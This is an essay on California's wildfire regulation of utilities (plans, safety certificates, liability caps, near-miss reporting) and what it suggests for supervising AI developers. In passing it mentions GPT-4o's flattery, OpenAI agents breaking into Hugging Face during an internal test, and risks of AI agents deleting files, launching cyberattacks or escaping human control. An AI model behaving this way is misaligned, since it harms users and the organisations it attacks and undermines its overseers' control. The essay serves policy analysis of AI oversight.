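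Regulators let the three companies recover about $40 billion in wildfire costs between 2019 and 2024, including both prevention and liability, according to *AB 1774* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's analysis of a bill on auditing this spending. In 2024, these costs made up 27% of PG&E's revenue requirement and 17% of each of the other two companies'.

Nobody can tell from the fires alone whether the money was well spent, because without it there might have been three more fires like Eaton or none.

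### Plans, certificates and executive pay

In 2019 the legislature set up a fund to help pay for damage from fires that utilities cause, with a target of about $21 billion, and tied it to new safety rules. Each utility had to submit a yearly wildfire mitigation plan explaining how it would inspect lines, trim trees and replace dangerous equipment. A new safety division inside the CPUC reviewed the plans. In July 2021 the division's work moved to a separate agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety).

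A company with an approved plan can get a one-year safety certification if it meets six other conditions, including having a safety committee on its board, a pay structure that rewards executives for safety, and quarterly reports on how it is carrying out the plan. Certification reduces the company's financial risk from a large fire. If a fire costs more than $1 billion, or more than the company's required insurance if that is higher, the company can claim the rest from the fund. The law presumes that a certified company acted reasonably. If the CPUC finds otherwise, the company must repay the fund, but only up to a cap, which Claims Journal's *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (2026) puts at $4.3 billion for Edison. An uncertified company that acted unreasonably must repay the full amount.

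Ball proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which certified developers would get protection from certain lawsuits, so California's experience is a fair warning. Energy Safety found at least one deficiency of the most serious type in each large company's 2020 plan. It approved the plans on condition that the companies fix the deficiencies, found the fixes insufficient, and issued the certifications anyway. The next year it began requiring companies to address critical problems before approval.

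The compliance review could also come too late. One company's certification for 2020 was valid from January 2021 to January 2022, but Energy Safety had until September 2022, eight months after the certification expired, to decide whether the company had carried out its 2020 plan. A six-week review of a chatbot that is updated every Monday has the same problem, because the version under review is replaced before the review ends.

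The state auditor wanted the legislature to require a good result on the latest completed assessment before each new certification. Energy Safety objected that a "backward-looking, punitive" use of certifications could weaken them as an incentive to invest in safety, according to Courthouse News. The objection has some merit, because the certification was partly meant to reassure lenders. But a company that can ignore one year's plan and still get the next certification has little reason to take the plan seriously. The California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses* records that the legislature had not acted on the recommendation by October 2022. Counsel Stack's *California § 8389* gives the law as amended in 2025, under which the director still "shall issue" a certificate to a company that documents the listed steps.

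Edison's certification was dated December 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the Eaton Fire started (Edison International, *Document Library*). The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety had stated in *Energy Safety Issues Safety Certification to San Diego Gas & Electric* (2022) that a certification doesn't confirm that a company has taken all possible steps to prevent fires. After the fire, the office gave Edison another one, now called simply a "certificate" (Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, *Energy Safety Issues Certificates to PG&E, SCE, SDG&E, and BVES*).

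Safety-related pay has had a visible but limited effect. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Edison International, the utility's parent company, cut its chief executive's bonus by 40% after the fire. His total pay for 2025 still rose by 20%, according to Pasadena Now's *Edison CEO’s Pay Rose 20% After Eaton Fire; Pasadena Legislator Vows Action* (2026). A supervisor of AI developers who wanted to use executive pay to encourage safety would have to look at the whole package, including shares, which at a fast-growing developer could easily be worth far more than any safety bonus.

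A separate safety agency can concentrate on fires, but the CPUC still controls the funding. In June 2026, Energy Safety let Edison lower its three-year targets for burying lines and raise its targets for insulated wire, because the latest rate case had reduced the funding (Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, *Energy Safety Issues Decision Approving Southern California Edison’s Petition to Amend*, 2026). Insulated wire may be better value, but it is awkward for one agency to approve a safety plan that another can decline to fund.

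A 2025 law tries to fix this by moving the plans from a yearly to a four-year cycle, matching the rate cases. It also gives Energy Safety nine months for each review instead of three. This schedule is sensible for towers and wires, but most AI models change in less than nine months.

### Joseph's case study for AI

Coby Joseph's *Case study: Safety standards on California utilities to prevent wildfires* (2023) is one of the few studies of utilities written to inform safety standards for AI developers. Joseph chose wildfires because a few companies created a growing danger that nobody knew how to measure well or remove cheaply.

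The main finding is that, once the risk was clearly catastrophic and rising, the state took roughly five to ten years or more to create standards that had a meaningful effect on every company. AI models change far too quickly for a delay that long. Before the legislature intervened, regulators lacked both the staff and the will to overcome the companies' opposition. Afterwards they needed several more years to build expertise, and in the meantime they approved plans with serious deficiencies.

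Joseph also found that companies tended to underrate rare disasters until they had caused one, even when a disaster could wipe out their profits. San Diego Gas & Electric improved its fire prevention after residents sued it over a 2007 fire. Other companies had the same warning but did much less. Regulators also generally waited until a company had caused a disaster before demanding much stricter standards of it. But the improvements in San Diego were useful elsewhere, because regulators later cited them when judging the other companies' plans.

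The experts Joseph interviewed thought legal liability had influenced companies much more than public penalties had. The amounts make this plausible. Lutz (2026) reports in *PG&E faces $22M penalty for Mosquito Fire under proposed agreement* that PG&E faced a proposed penalty of $22 million for a 2022 fire that burned more than 75,000 acres. The most Edison could have to repay the fund is almost 200 times as large.

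Liability may have become a weaker incentive since then. Petersen (2026), in *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters*, reports that Edison expects to pay for little or none of the damage from the Eaton Fire, despite around 2,000 lawsuits. If Edison is right, California has given up much of the incentive that Joseph's experts considered most effective. It did so partly to keep utilities solvent.

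Joseph's last important warning is that regulators may hesitate to deny a company its certification, because doing so could raise its borrowing costs, its customers' bills and its risk of bankruptcy. The company knows this, which weakens the threat. In August 2026, California's legislature refused to give utilities more protection from wildfire claims. Shares in PG&E and Edison's parent company fell by 20% and 23% (DiGangi, 2026, *Wildfire costs loom over California legislative session*). PG&E said it would defer $2 billion of capital spending, and Edison's chief executive warned that a downgrade to junk status would cost customers hundreds of millions of dollars. These may be honest descriptions of the companies' finances, but they also show how hard it is to be strict with a company that provides an essential service.

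Joseph acknowledges the study's limits. It took about 65 hours of research, interviews and writing. The four people interviewed were a Stanford scholar who advises Energy Safety, that agency's former deputy director, a lawyer for the consumer group TURN, and Joseph's father, also a lawyer. None represented a utility. The comparison between liability and penalties rests on their opinions and would be hard to test with only three companies in one state. The findings on slow rules and reluctant regulators are the best supported, because the state auditor had reached similar conclusions from official records the year before.

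### Leading indicators and near misses

If catastrophes are too rare to count, a regulator can count events that tend to come before them, such as ignitions. California's electrical equipment starts about 320 fires a year, most of them small. Chance alone would move that number by only about 18 from one year to the next, though weather can move it much more. PG&E could therefore report a 46% drop within months of changing its settings. By contrast, a company that causes a catastrophic fire once every five years on average would need 15 years without one after a safety improvement to show with 95% confidence that its rate had fallen at all.

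A leading indicator is useful only if it tracks the danger. In 2019, PG&E did most of its extra tree trimming in the less risky parts of its fire-prone areas. A court-appointed monitor also found that PG&E had inspected about 1,000 transmission towers outside the dangerous areas and done none of its planned extra inspections in the most dangerous areas. Counting only the trees trimmed or towers inspected would have made this work look adequate. Energy Safety should have weighted the work by risk, and the auditor criticized it for approving plans that didn't explain how companies set their priorities.

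The record before the Eaton Fire is harder to interpret. Bay News 9's *Report records show Edison towers in Altadena fire zone had ignition risk* (2025) describes 94 open work orders on lines near the suspected origin, some of which Edison had flagged as ignition risks. More than a year later, an audit of Edison's 2024 tree trimming found progress on 12 of 13 measures and one remaining deficiency, open work orders (Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, *Energy Safety Releases Southern California Edison’s 2024 Vegetation Management Audit Report*, 2026). Finishing all of those orders might not have prevented the fire, because the official cause was arcing on an idle tower, although overdue work looks like a warning a regulator should act on.

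Idle lines seem to have received much less attention. Edison had 355 miles of them in high-risk areas, 305 of them beside live lines, which can electrify an idle one. When Energy Safety asked in mid-2025 which idle lines posed that risk, Edison replied that it "has not done a line by line analysis", according to ArcaMax. The line suspected of causing the fire had been out of service since 1971, according to Claremont McKenna College's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. A 2005 rule let companies keep such lines until executives decided they were permanently abandoned. In both this case and that of GPT-4o's flattery, the existing checks did not cover the hazard.

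Near misses, in which a safeguard or luck prevents a disaster, can reveal hazards like these. California learns of some near misses through power shutoffs, in which companies turn lines off during dangerous winds. The state auditor reviewed 15 shutoff reports, and 11 described wind damage, such as branches on wires, that might have started a fire if the lines had been on. Finding such damage is partial evidence that the shutoff was worthwhile, and the company learns what to repair.

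Learning from a near miss requires more than reporting it. In 2019 a steel part on an Edison tower failed minutes before the Saddleridge Fire began. The chief executive of Edison's parent company has acknowledged that Edison's changes after the 2025 fires included replacing that type of part. American aviation has a better system. Since 1976, pilots have reported their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

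An AI supervisor could copy this by having developers report cases in which an agent tried to do something forbidden and its permissions stopped it, or in which one safeguard failed and another caught the problem. The supervisor shouldn't reward developers for having fewer near misses, because Edison's safety bonuses led to underreporting of injuries. It should penalize developers for failing to report a near miss or fix its cause.

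The AI industry had a very public warning in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI has since changed some of its procedures, and California has sued, but no government appears to have adopted a binding new rule because of the incident. The commitments developers signed in September are voluntary. Five months is little time for a legislature to act, but a developer can replace its best model in that time. If the wildfire pattern repeats, governments will impose strict rules only after a much worse incident, and perhaps only on the company that caused it.

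### Which AI risks need a barrier before release

A barrier is a safeguard or an approval that has to be in place before the danger arises. Buried and insulated power lines are barriers, and they work without anyone predicting which branch will fall. But they are expensive and slow to install. In 2020, California's utilities strengthened 1,540 miles of line, while nearly 40,000 miles of bare wire remained in fire-prone areas. At that pace, strengthening the rest would take about 26 years. AI barriers can be much quicker to install, because a filter or a restriction on internet access is mostly software.

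Whether an update deserves a barrier depends on the size of the possible harm and the chance that the update causes it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a six-week review would prevent 80% of the catastrophes that updates would otherwise cause, and each week of delay costs $10 million. The review is worth its $60 million cost if

0.8 × chance of catastrophe × $100 billion > $60 million

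A full review is worthwhile if the chance that an update will cause a catastrophe is at least about 1 in 1,300. A two-day automated check that prevents 40% of catastrophes costs about $3 million in delay and is worthwhile if the chance is at least 1 in 14,000. Based on these numbers, a supervisor would reserve full reviews for updates that could add dangerous abilities or weaken a critical safeguard, and would run the quick check on many others.

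No one knows these chances accurately, and developers can't learn them from experience in time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,300 per update, a developer would need about 4,000 updates without a catastrophe, or roughly 75 years of weekly updates. The choice therefore has to depend on the type of harm. The table shows one way to divide the risks, based on judgment.

| Risk | Can a supervisor count failures? | Can the developer undo the harm? | Main control |
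|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, odd tone, needless refusals | Yes | Mostly | Measure after release and roll back |
| Mistakes in everyday advice | Yes, in samples | Often | Measure after release and roll back |
| Bad replies to people in crisis | Yes, in large samples | Not for the person harmed | Test first, release to a few users, then measure |
| Agents that delete files or leak data | Yes | Sometimes | Limit permissions first, then measure |
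| Help with biological weapons | Not in time | No | Approval and a tested filter before release |
| Large cyberattacks by AI agents | Not in time | No | Isolation during training, approval before release |
| A model that escapes human control | Not in time | Perhaps not | Isolation and approval before internal use |

The utility model works fairly well for the first two rows because there are many failures to count, each does limited damage, and the developer can return to an older version within a day or so. The middle rows need some of both approaches, because an average can improve while a few people suffer serious harm.

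The last three rows call for approval beforehand. Rolling back a model doesn't take dangerous instructions away from someone who has already copied them. For cyberattacks and loss of control, even approval before public release may be too late, since a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. The supervisor would still take measurements in these cases, but of leading indicators, such as how often expert testers get past the filter.

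A supervisor could avoid a full review every week by approving a biological-weapons filter together with a maximum level of ability for the model behind it. Updates could then go ahead without a new review unless they changed the filter or raised the model's test score above that level. This works only if the ability tests are good, so the supervisor would be wise to set the level well below the point of real danger.

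Refusing approval is a harder problem. Energy Safety could in principle reject a utility's plan, but doing so would have hurt the utility and its customers. A supervisor of AI models can refuse more easily, because people can keep using the old version when a new one is rejected. It should therefore approve versions and safeguards separately, rather than issue a single certificate on which the company's whole business depends. It would also need a quick way to approve urgent repairs.

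Even so, dependence on AI could make refusal difficult. If hospitals, banks and government departments come to rely on one developer, or expect its next model to protect them from hackers, the supervisor will face the same pressure as California's regulators. Governments can reduce this pressure by keeping contracts with more than one developer and making sure their own systems can run on an older model for several months.
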